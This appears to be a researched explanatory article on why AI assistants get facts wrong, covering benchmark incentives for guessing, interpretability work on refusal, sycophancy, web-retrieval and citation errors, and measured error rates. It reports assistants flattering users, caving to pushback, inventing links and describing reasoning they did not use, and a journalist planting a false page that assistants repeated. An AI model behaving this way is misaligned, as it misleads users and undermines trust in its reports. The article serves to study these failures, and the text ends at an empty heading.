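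When the questions stated the marking scheme, the method raised the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question. They answered too often even though they had been told the penalty for an error. Stating the marking scheme, which the paper calls an open rubric, evidently doesn't cure overconfidence by itself, but it means that developers who reduce overconfidence no longer get lower scores for doing so.

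It is harder to say how much the tests are to blame. A test score doesn't change a model's weights, and OpenAI grants that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that developers choose their data, designs and training methods partly by the resulting scores, so the scores shape the model indirectly. This is plausible, but the SimpleQA results show only that guessing raises scores, not that models guess for that reason. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two by experiment. Its own design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but an honest reply looks different.

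There is more direct evidence that rewards matter when they are part of training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. This also leaves developers with less of an excuse to blame the tests, because a company can reward abstention in its own training however public leaderboards score it. The company may have to accept a lower ranking as a result.

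A test with stated penalties also doesn't check whether an assistant can judge how much a mistake would matter. In ordinary use the assistant has to judge this itself, because people don't state it in their questions. Someone asking how many people a lift can hold needs a more cautious answer than someone asking about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and see some value in tests with hidden penalties, which do check for this ability.

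### When a name seems familiar

To abstain, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) described such a sign in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. The researchers broke the network's activity into "features", patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these affect one another.

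The researchers found that the model refuses to answer by default, although they had expected to find something that made it refuse when it lacked the answer. A group of features standing for "can't answer" is active whenever someone asks the assistant a question. If the question names something very familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and suppress the refusal. When asked about Michael Batkin, who is not a famous person, the model declined to answer because nothing had suppressed the default.

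The researchers checked this by artificially switching on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then replied quite consistently that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since changing the features changed the answer.

Misfires also happen without any intervention. The model may recognise a person's name but have almost no other information about them. Recognising the name can be enough to suppress the refusal, so the model answers without the information it needs. In one such error that the researchers traced, the model was asked about a paper by an author whose name it recognised. It could not recall one, so it named a plausible one.

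This makes an assistant most likely to state falsehoods about subjects it half knows. It may do well on very famous people, because it has the facts, and on complete unknowns, because it declines to answer. In between are minor politicians, local companies and academics with a modest web presence, whose names appear in training data often enough to seem familiar but whose details appear once or never. The theorem about once-seen facts and the pathway inside Claude fit together well here, but they come from separate research and nobody has shown that one explains the other.

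Anthropic says that the method captures only part of the computation even on short prompts, that some of what it finds may be a product of the tools, and that a person needs hours to trace a prompt of a few dozen words. The case studies are also ones in which the method worked. And the features may reflect only a guess, based on the name, about what the model is likely to know, rather than knowledge of what it does know.

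*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) looked for a similar mechanism in other models. Only one of them, Google's Gemma-4-12B, refused questions in a way that the study could analyse. Of 42 well-known athletes, it refused to answer questions on seven. When a refused athlete was compared with an answered one, the model's internal familiarity signal was lower for the refused athlete about 95% of the time. Seven refusals is a very small sample, but pushing well-known names towards "unfamiliar" inside the network also raised the refusal rate steadily.

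The same study found that familiarity and refusal are separate signals in Gemma. Suppressing refusal late in the network made the model answer but left the familiarity signal unchanged. A model can therefore register a name as unfamiliar and answer anyway. If this holds more widely, some confident errors occur because later processing overrides a signal that the model doesn't know the answer. That would fit the account based on incentives, because training that rewards answering could weaken the link between the two signals without removing either.

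A model's explanation of its answer is a poor guide to how it produced that answer. Claude added 36 and 59 by running two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that researchers could find no trace of. A user who asks an assistant to justify a doubtful answer may therefore only get more text that sounds plausible.

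### Agreeing with the user

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the user gave a wrong hint about the answer to a hard maths problem. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested number. This is an example of sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. It differs from the errors described above because the model may be able to give the right answer when nobody has suggested a wrong one.

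Fine-tuning on human judgements can teach this habit. People usually choose the better of two replies, and developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict those choices. The assistant then learns to produce replies that score highly. If people choose the agreeable reply over the correct one even some of the time, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores, and the assistant learns to agree. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the judges may not notice that they prefer to be agreed with.

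Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they studied. The assistants praised an argument more warmly when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer with "Are you sure?", they often apologised and changed it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In a set of human comparisons that developers had used in training, agreement with the user's views was among the features that best predicted which reply people chose. Both people and preference models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

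These models are long obsolete, but the mechanism reappeared publicly in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company later wrote that, as well as flattering people, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

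OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and in trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

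User approval creates the same incentive problem as benchmarks. A thumbs-up records whether a person liked the reply, and someone who doesn't know the answer can't reward accuracy. Asking more users would not help if they share the same preference. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The study dealt with personal conflicts, not facts, so its percentages don't measure how often an assistant will confirm a false date. But the participants' ratings show why a company that trains on approval, or measures success by return visits, would have to work deliberately against sycophancy.

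Sycophantic agreement can also look like confirmation. A user who suspects that an answer is wrong and writes "Isn't it actually 1987?" may get agreement whether or not 1987 is right. Asking the question again in a new conversation, without mentioning 1987, removes the cue, but it doesn't help if the model has learned the wrong date.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

The theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies to calibrated models, and developers can reduce errors in later training at the expense of calibration. The title might suggest that language models will always hallucinate, as several researchers and journalists have argued, but Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject that reading.

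*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It describes a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and that replies "I don't know" to anything neither can handle. The program can answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and it never makes anything up. OpenAI likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

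OpenAI adds that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can safely decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate each time whether its answer is likely to be correct. Limited ability therefore doesn't make confident guessing unavoidable, and larger models don't automatically become better at avoiding it.

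The database in the counterexample is hardly an assistant. People use assistants because they will respond to almost any question in any wording, and the database can't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* itself cites theoretical work on this tension, by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. That work shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A system that always abstains is an extreme case of the second outcome.

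Abstaining also prevents errors only on questions where the model's confidence is low. In the 100-question example, the cautious model still got 3 wrong, although answering those questions was the right choice under every penalty in the table. To avoid those errors, it would have had to decline all 60 questions it answered and lose 57 correct answers. Abstaining would not prevent a falsehood that appears so often in the training text that the model gives it a high probability, either. OpenAI seems right to object that developers could eliminate most confident guessing without making their assistants useless. But an assistant that answers a wide range of questions will still be wrong some of the time, even if it never overstates its certainty.

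## Why do assistants that search the web still get facts wrong?

Searching the web can supply facts that a model never learned, but it also creates new errors. The assistant can go wrong when it turns the question into a search, chooses pages, reads them, writes an answer or attaches links.

### One question, step by step

In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). One question was whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, an accusation that followed his gesture at a rally for Donald Trump's inauguration. The answers to this question contained most of the kinds of error that retrieval can produce.

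An assistant first converts the user's words into search terms, so any restriction or ambiguity in the question can affect the search. Radio France asked Gemini to use Radio France sources where possible, which steered it towards one broadcaster's output. Ambiguity can do more damage. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) records that when the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne asked why the name was changing to the Gulf of America, ChatGPT explained the renaming of the Persian Gulf, although Trump had renamed the Gulf of Mexico. An outsider can't tell whether the search or the writing caused that mistake. Confusing two people or companies in this way may be defamatory, and a German court has already held Google liable for false AI Overviews, as Bonk (2026) reports in *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers*.

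Next, the assistant chooses pages. For the question about Musk, Gemini chose a satirical Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" and presented its jokes as evidence that he had made the salute. A listener would know the programme was comedy, but a transcript may give few signs of it. A page can also be accurate when it is published but out of date when the assistant uses it. Copilot relied on a 2023 article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC when it said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not joined. When Copilot gave this answer, NATO had 32 members, including Sweden.

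The sources cited in Google's AI Overviews often differ from the top search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, ran 3,611 health questions through Google in September 2026. The overviews cited only 44% of the pages that ranked in the top five ordinary results, and they favoured commercial health publishers over universities and government services. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied trending searches in March and April 2026. The sites cited in those overviews were more credible on average than the whole first page of results, but slightly less credible than the top three. So in both studies, the first few ordinary results were slightly better sources than those the overviews used.

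An assistant can find the right page and still get the answer wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an AI Overview that found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. In May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the current pope, although the source it cited reported that he had died and that Leo XIV had succeeded him. The model had probably seen Francis described as pope so often in training that this outweighed the cited source. Sources can also disagree. Another AI Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contained conflicting information.

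The model then writes the answer token by token, even when it is quoting someone. In the answer about Musk, Gemini put a line from the Radio France segment in quotation marks but changed its tense and added "non, non", which is not in the broadcaster's transcript. Other assistants drew conclusions that no source stated. Copilot implied that the reaction to the alleged salute had led Musk to resign as Trump's adviser. Perplexity found nothing about the gesture on the Georgian news site 1tv.ge and wrote that, according to the site, Musk had not made the salute.

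Finally, the assistant attaches links, which may not support its answer. Gemini's link for the Radio France segment opened an unrelated video from the British newspaper The Telegraph. In an answer about Turkey, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", a policy that does not exist either. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, an overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the assistant may write its answer first and then look for pages that seem to match, but they could not test this because they could see only the finished overviews.

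### How often do citations fail?

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) ran an early test of eight AI search tools for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. They tested the tools in February 2025 and published the results that March in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave each tool one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tool had to provide the article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

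The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free versions but also got more wrong, because they declined less often. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

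Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a tool could not always open the article, but it could still have reported that. Access didn't guarantee correct answers either. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, yet Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. However, people rarely ask an assistant to identify an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query once. Newer products have also replaced the ones they tested, so the percentages are best read as a record of early 2025.

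In the broadcasters' study a few months later, 31% of answers had a significant sourcing problem, such as a missing source or one that did not support the claim. Gemini had such a problem in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants each had one in less than 25%.

Invented links have since become less common, but they still occur. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten models and research tools. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links did not open. They counted 3–13% of links as invented because the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page either, though this count is approximate because the archive misses some real pages. Among links from "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report, 10.7% were invented, compared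 with 4.8% for ordinary assistants with search. Google's deep research tool gave an average of 113 links per question, and 13% of them were invented, so a long list of references does not mean the references are reliable.

Dead links are also the easiest citation error to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of links that failed to open fell below 1%. It is much harder to check whether a working page supports the sentence that cites it. Three studies from 2026 used AI models to check this for Google's AI Overviews.

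| Study | Questions | What the checker compared each claim with | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | The passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | All the readable pages cited anywhere in the overview | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | The pages cited for that particular statement | 57% |

The 67% figure comes from Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi, which ran the analysis for the New York Times, sells tools for building checking models like the one it used. The three results differ partly because the studies used different questions and partly because some tests were stricter than others. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, even in broader terms. They did not read social media pages, and if those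 supported every claim in doubt, their figure would rise to about 95%. Agnoli and colleagues' checker was stricter than people, so they corrected its raw result of 47% to 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Their test is the closest match to what someone does when they click the link beside a sentence to check it. It leaves out the 21% of statements that made a factual claim with no link.

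A claim can be true even if the cited sources don't support it. In Webb's analysis, 91% of overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. In his comparison of two versions of Gemini on the same 158 questions, the newer version gave more correct answers (94%, up from 89%) but fewer that were both correct and fully supported (38%, down from 52%). Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and its score for accuracy and completeness on criteria written by doctors. A company can therefore improve its citations without making its answers more accurate, and vice versa.

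### Pages written for assistants to repeat

Shortly after Google launched AI Overviews, one recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. That was an accident, but people can also publish false pages so that assistants will repeat them. In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easy this was. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he posted an article on his personal website ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. It cited an invented contest in South Dakota and put him first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact.

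Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for the subject of Germain's page, so it had little competition. The test doesn't show that one blog post could change an assistant's answer about the capital of France. Germain expects assistants to do well on common knowledge, where a vast number of sources agree, and worse on product recommendations, local businesses and recent news.

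A Business Insider journalist then tried to take the title with a rival article and failed. Germain's best explanation is that several other posts had repeated his original claim, as had his BBC report, though it said the claim was false. If he is right, exposing a planted falsehood can make assistants more likely to repeat it, because the exposure adds another page that matches the search.

Germain also found companies doing this for profit. In one case, an assistant's information about a medical product came from a fake study that a company had put online. In others, assistants used promotional pages to answer financial questions. He cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product or service of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a list in which a company ranked itself first. That figure is second-hand, and such a list may be biased without containing anything false.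 Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

Assistants also take some of their evidence from pages written by other language models, and they may repeat those models' errors with a citation attached. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and ran the cited pages through a program that detects AI-written text. The program classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. This figure doesn't measure inaccuracy or deliberate deception, since some of those pages may be accurate and people can plant falsehoods without using AI.

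### Why a citation can make an error more convincing

On an ordinary search results page, a reader would see that the hot dog ranking came from the website of the man in first place. An assistant's summary can hide that conflict of interest behind a small link that few people open.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how such links affect trust. Their 303 participants asked questions of their own choice and got ChatGPT's answers with no links, one link or five. The researchers added the links after ChatGPT generated the answers, using some relevant links and some taken at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with links more, even when the links were random, although relevant links raised trust further. Five links had no more effect than one. Participants looked at the links in only about 10% of the answers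 that had them, and those who looked tended to trust the answer less. Doubt may have led them to look, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found the same effect in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Links made people trust AI search results more and be more willing to share them, and broken or invented links worked as well as valid ones. Radio France's name could therefore have made Gemini's claim about Musk more convincing, even though the broadcaster was joking.

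Retrieval still seems to help on balance. It can supply recent news that a model could not have learned in training. AI Overviews correctly answered 91% of the questions it was given from SimpleQA, a test designed for models without web access. On that test, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini got only about a fifth right. Those are different and smaller models, so retrieval can't account for the whole gap. But Ding and colleagues cite earlier research in which retrieval tended to reduce inaccurate answers, and Google says that its results are more accurate with web search.

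Searching the web probably helps more with some questions than with others. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, overviews without citations earned 40% of the available points on the doctors' criteria for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39%. Much general medical advice appears so often in training text that a model may not need to look it up. However, the researchers did not test the same questions with and without retrieval, and an overview without links may still have used web pages.

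A cited error is also easier to catch, but only if someone opens the link. Anyone who followed the link that Gemini attributed to Radio France would have landed on a Telegraph video and known that something was wrong.

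## How often are the answers wrong?

Testers have found problems in as few as 9% and as many as 81% of assistants' answers to questions about the news. The lower figure is the share of ChatGPT's answers that contained a factual error in a 2026 test. The higher figure comes from a 2025 test of four assistants and counts answers with any kind of flaw, including a missing source. There is no single error rate for assistants, because each figure depends on the questions asked, the products tested and what counted as an error.

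### Questions about the news

The 81% comes from the study by the EBU and the BBC that supplied the examples about Musk and the pope. Journalists at the 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers to the 30 shared questions. They assessed accuracy, sourcing and context, and checked whether the assistant had separated opinion from fact and whether it had added a slant that its source lacked. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, which included misquotation, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false.

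The ranking of the products also depends on the measure. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate for Copilot (37%), ChatGPT (36%) or Perplexity (30%). Counting only significant problems with accuracy, all four had rates between 18% and 22%.

Results varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", the highest rate of any question. The trade war question has no settled answer, so its rate partly reflects how journalists think an assistant should handle a dispute. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which few members of the public would do.

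Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a larger test from 2026. The company gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer matters, and collected 12,542 answers. About 30% contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. Many of the errors about finance were small, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars.

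Forum AI used AI judges that it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The remaining disagreement could easily shift a rate by a few points, so the order of Claude and Grok means little, but it is less likely to explain the whole gap between 9% and 41%. Forum AI also warns that an answer about the US midterm elections has a 90% chance of being flawed, but it counts partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled media as flaws. About one in three answers on topics relevant to voters contained a factual error.

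Grok had the highest error rate in that test but ranked first in another. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), experts in 15 countries rated short descriptions that eight free chatbots wrote in 2025, on subjects such as India's caste system and Britain's National Health Service. The countries' average marks for factuality ranged from about 3.75 to 4.38 out of 5, on a scale starting at 1. Grok had the highest overall average, 4.59, which covered neutrality, balance and tone as well as factuality.

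NewsBench counts a long answer with one wrong date as inaccurate, but an expert might still give it a 4. An answer also has fewer ways to be wrong if it leaves out dates, percentages and names, as the experts noticed the chatbots tended to do.

Most of these tests record one answer to each question, but an assistant's answer can change from day to day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks of testing. The charity's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day and graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. They describe the results as "mixed". The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods surrounding some of the more sensitive ones. But chatbots sometimes gave old policies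 or figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

### Money, rights and public services

In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health, diet, consumer rights and travel. Its experts marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included advising people to consult a professional. Overall scores ran from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. ChatGPT, the most used tool in an accompanying survey, scored 64%. The scores combine all five criteria, so 64% doesn't mean that 36% of the answers were wrong.

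In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin explains that Which? put a deliberate mistake or garbled wording into one question in each of the four subject areas. One of these questions asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", but the yearly limit for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the limit, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. Real users make such mistakes too, though perhaps less often than in this test, where one question in ten contained them.

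The assistants also gave risky advice in reply to ordinary questions. Gemini suggested withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract. Google's AI Overview and Meta AI said that people could leave any broadband contract without penalty if speeds fell short, but this applies only to providers that have signed a voluntary code. ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the free government service but also to tax-refund companies of a kind notorious for high fees.

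In another test in 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT invented a product. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. The tools also tended to give American information unless the question mentioned the UK.

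Google replied that 15 queries were not a representative sample. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had given different results in the company's own tests with search switched on, and that the chatbot was no substitute for a licensed financial adviser. Microsoft also said its AI services were not meant to replace professional advice, and encouraged people to check the answers.

Google is right that 15 questions can't reliably rank five products. Perplexity came first in the 2025 test and joint last in 2026. But a single question can show that an assistant sometimes quotes an old tax rate. OpenAI's point about search may be a fair description of its technology, but Which? had noted in 2025 that search options are often off by default, and many people never change their default settings.

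The largest set of everyday questions comes from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, used a language model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from pages on gov.uk, the UK government's website. They modelled the wording on questions people had posted in online forums. They tested 11 language models on part of the set, using 7,355 questions for most models and 500 for the four ChatGPT models.

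A further model split each reply into separate claims and checked each claim against the reference answer. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score for the reply combines them:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

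Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, where 1 is perfect. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's replies scored 0.96 or more, but its average was 0.81. Scores of zero on about 15% of replies and 0.96 on the rest would give the same average and nearly the same spread. Someone asking about benefits or tax would usually get a very good answer and occasionally a bad one. Even the most cautious model declined to answer only 1.4% of questions. ODI concludes that giving no advice on such questions is better than giving bad advice.

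The scores are rough. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, graded the replies and was probably lenient. It marked most of Claude 4.5 Haiku's claims as supported, even though Haiku made about 17 more claims per reply than the reference answers contained. The grader could also reject true claims that the reference answers had left out. Majithia and colleagues checked 100 samples by hand and found only minor differences between the grader's judgements and their own.

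### Questions with one right answer

Each question in OpenAI's SimpleQA has one short, settled answer, which leaves graders less room to disagree. Oumi used these questions to test Google's AI Overviews. According to The Decoder, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Webb notes that this counts only the answer to the question. An overview that gave the right year for an event but the wrong city would still count as correct if the question was about the year.

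Google replied that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. It prefers a smaller, corrected version that its own researchers made. Webb answers that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions, so correcting the questions might remove up to about a third of the 9% error rate.

Google's objection about ordinary searches is stronger. SimpleQA's questions are difficult, and people also ask Google many easy ones, so its error rate on everyday factual searches is probably lower than 9%. The Decoder adds that the study did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

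In a closed-book test, such as SimpleQA in its original use, the model has to answer from training alone. A newer and harder one is AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is

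100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right answer gains, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test began in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of questions correctly, compared with 36% for Claude, but scored lower because they also gave more wrong answers.

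The newest models do far better. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting gets 79% of the questions right and scores 67. The difference means it gets about 12% wrong. On the remaining 9%, it abstains or gives a partly correct answer. So even the leading model gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

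Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. If a model with that rate got 60% of the questions right, only 1.6% of all its replies would be wrong (4% of the other 40%). LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%, but it is a tiny model that presumably knows very little and usually declines to answer. A low hallucination rate therefore suggests that a model is cautious, but a useful assistant also needs knowledge.

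The company got these scores by testing language models directly. An assistant adds retrieval and its developer's instructions, and its free version may use a weaker model, so the scores don't measure the error rates of consumer assistants.

### Why the figures differ so much

| Test | Who or what graded | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, news, 2025 | Journalists | Any flaw | 81% |
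| EBU, news, 2025 | Journalists | A significant flaw | 45% |
| EBU, news, 2025 | Journalists | A significant flaw in accuracy | 20% |
| Forum AI, news, 2026 | AI judges | At least one factual error | 30% |
| Webb, AI Overviews, 2026 | AI judges | A wrong answer, or any claim that the cited pages don't support | 61% |
| Webb, AI Overviews, 2026 | AI judge | A wrong answer to the question | 9% |
| Artificial Analysis, best score, 2026 | AI judge | A wrong answer to the question | 12% |

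The three EBU rows describe the same answers, but the strictest definition gives a rate four times as high as the narrowest. In the two rows for AI Overviews, the stricter definition gives a rate nearly seven times as high.

The difficulty of the question matters about as much. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes a test, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which the accuracy of 15 models fell to 33.8% on questions that required policy analysis. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026) describes a study of the US midterms in which chatbots got 5.1% of all voter questions wrong but 13.9% of those about how to vote. Language models wrote that article, so its numbers need checking against the original study.

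The climate test also showed that all 15 models eventually accepted false claims when users challenged their answers. Most audits would miss these errors because they record only the first reply to each question.

Another cause is the difference between counting claims and counting answers. Suppose an answer makes 20 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the answer has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error, even though only 2% of claims are wrong. Getting that chance below 5% would require each claim to be right about 99.7% of the time.

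Longer answers do worse by this measure even when their individual claims are equally reliable. With 10 claims, the chance of at least one error is 18%, and with 40 it is 55%. An assistant that writes long, detailed answers can therefore look much less accurate in a test like NewsBench than one that writes short answers.

In practice the errors are not independent. An assistant that misreads a source or confuses two people will get several claims wrong at once, and its other answers may contain no errors. With 20 claims per answer, the share of answers containing an error could range from 2%, if all the claims in an answer are right or wrong together, to 40%, if no answer contains more than one error. Oumi's results suggest some clustering. Oumi found that 67% of claims were supported. If every overview made five claims, each with an independent 67% chance of support, only 14% of overviews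 would have been fully supported, but at least 39% were.

Accuracy can also depend on the version of the product. The EBU study and the second Which? test used free versions, which most people probably use. Paid versions may run better models, but they don't always make fewer mistakes, as the Tow Center found with Perplexity and Grok.

Human and AI graders also make different kinds of mistakes. Journalists may hold an assistant to their own professional standards, and two of them may disagree about what is "significant". An AI grader can mark thousands of answers for little money, but it can be consistently too strict or too lenient. In the September 2026 study of health questions, the AI grader was much stricter than people, so researchers raised its estimate of the share of claims that were supported from 47% to 57%.

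### A small percentage of a very large number

Even a very accurate assistant gives many wrong answers if enough people use it. An assistant with an error rate of 1% gives ten million wrong answers to one billion questions.

*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) puts Google's traffic at more than five trillion searches a year. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, estimates that up to 225 billion summaries a year are false. That number follows if half of searches show an overview and 9% of the overviews are wrong. It comes to about 600 million a day, or 26 million an hour.

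The 9% is the weak part of this estimate because it comes from SimpleQA's difficult questions. If the rate for ordinary searches were 1%, the total would fall to 25 billion a year, which is still nearly 70 million a day. Neither total is a count of people misled, because many searches are trivial and some people scroll past the summary.

### Are assistants getting better?

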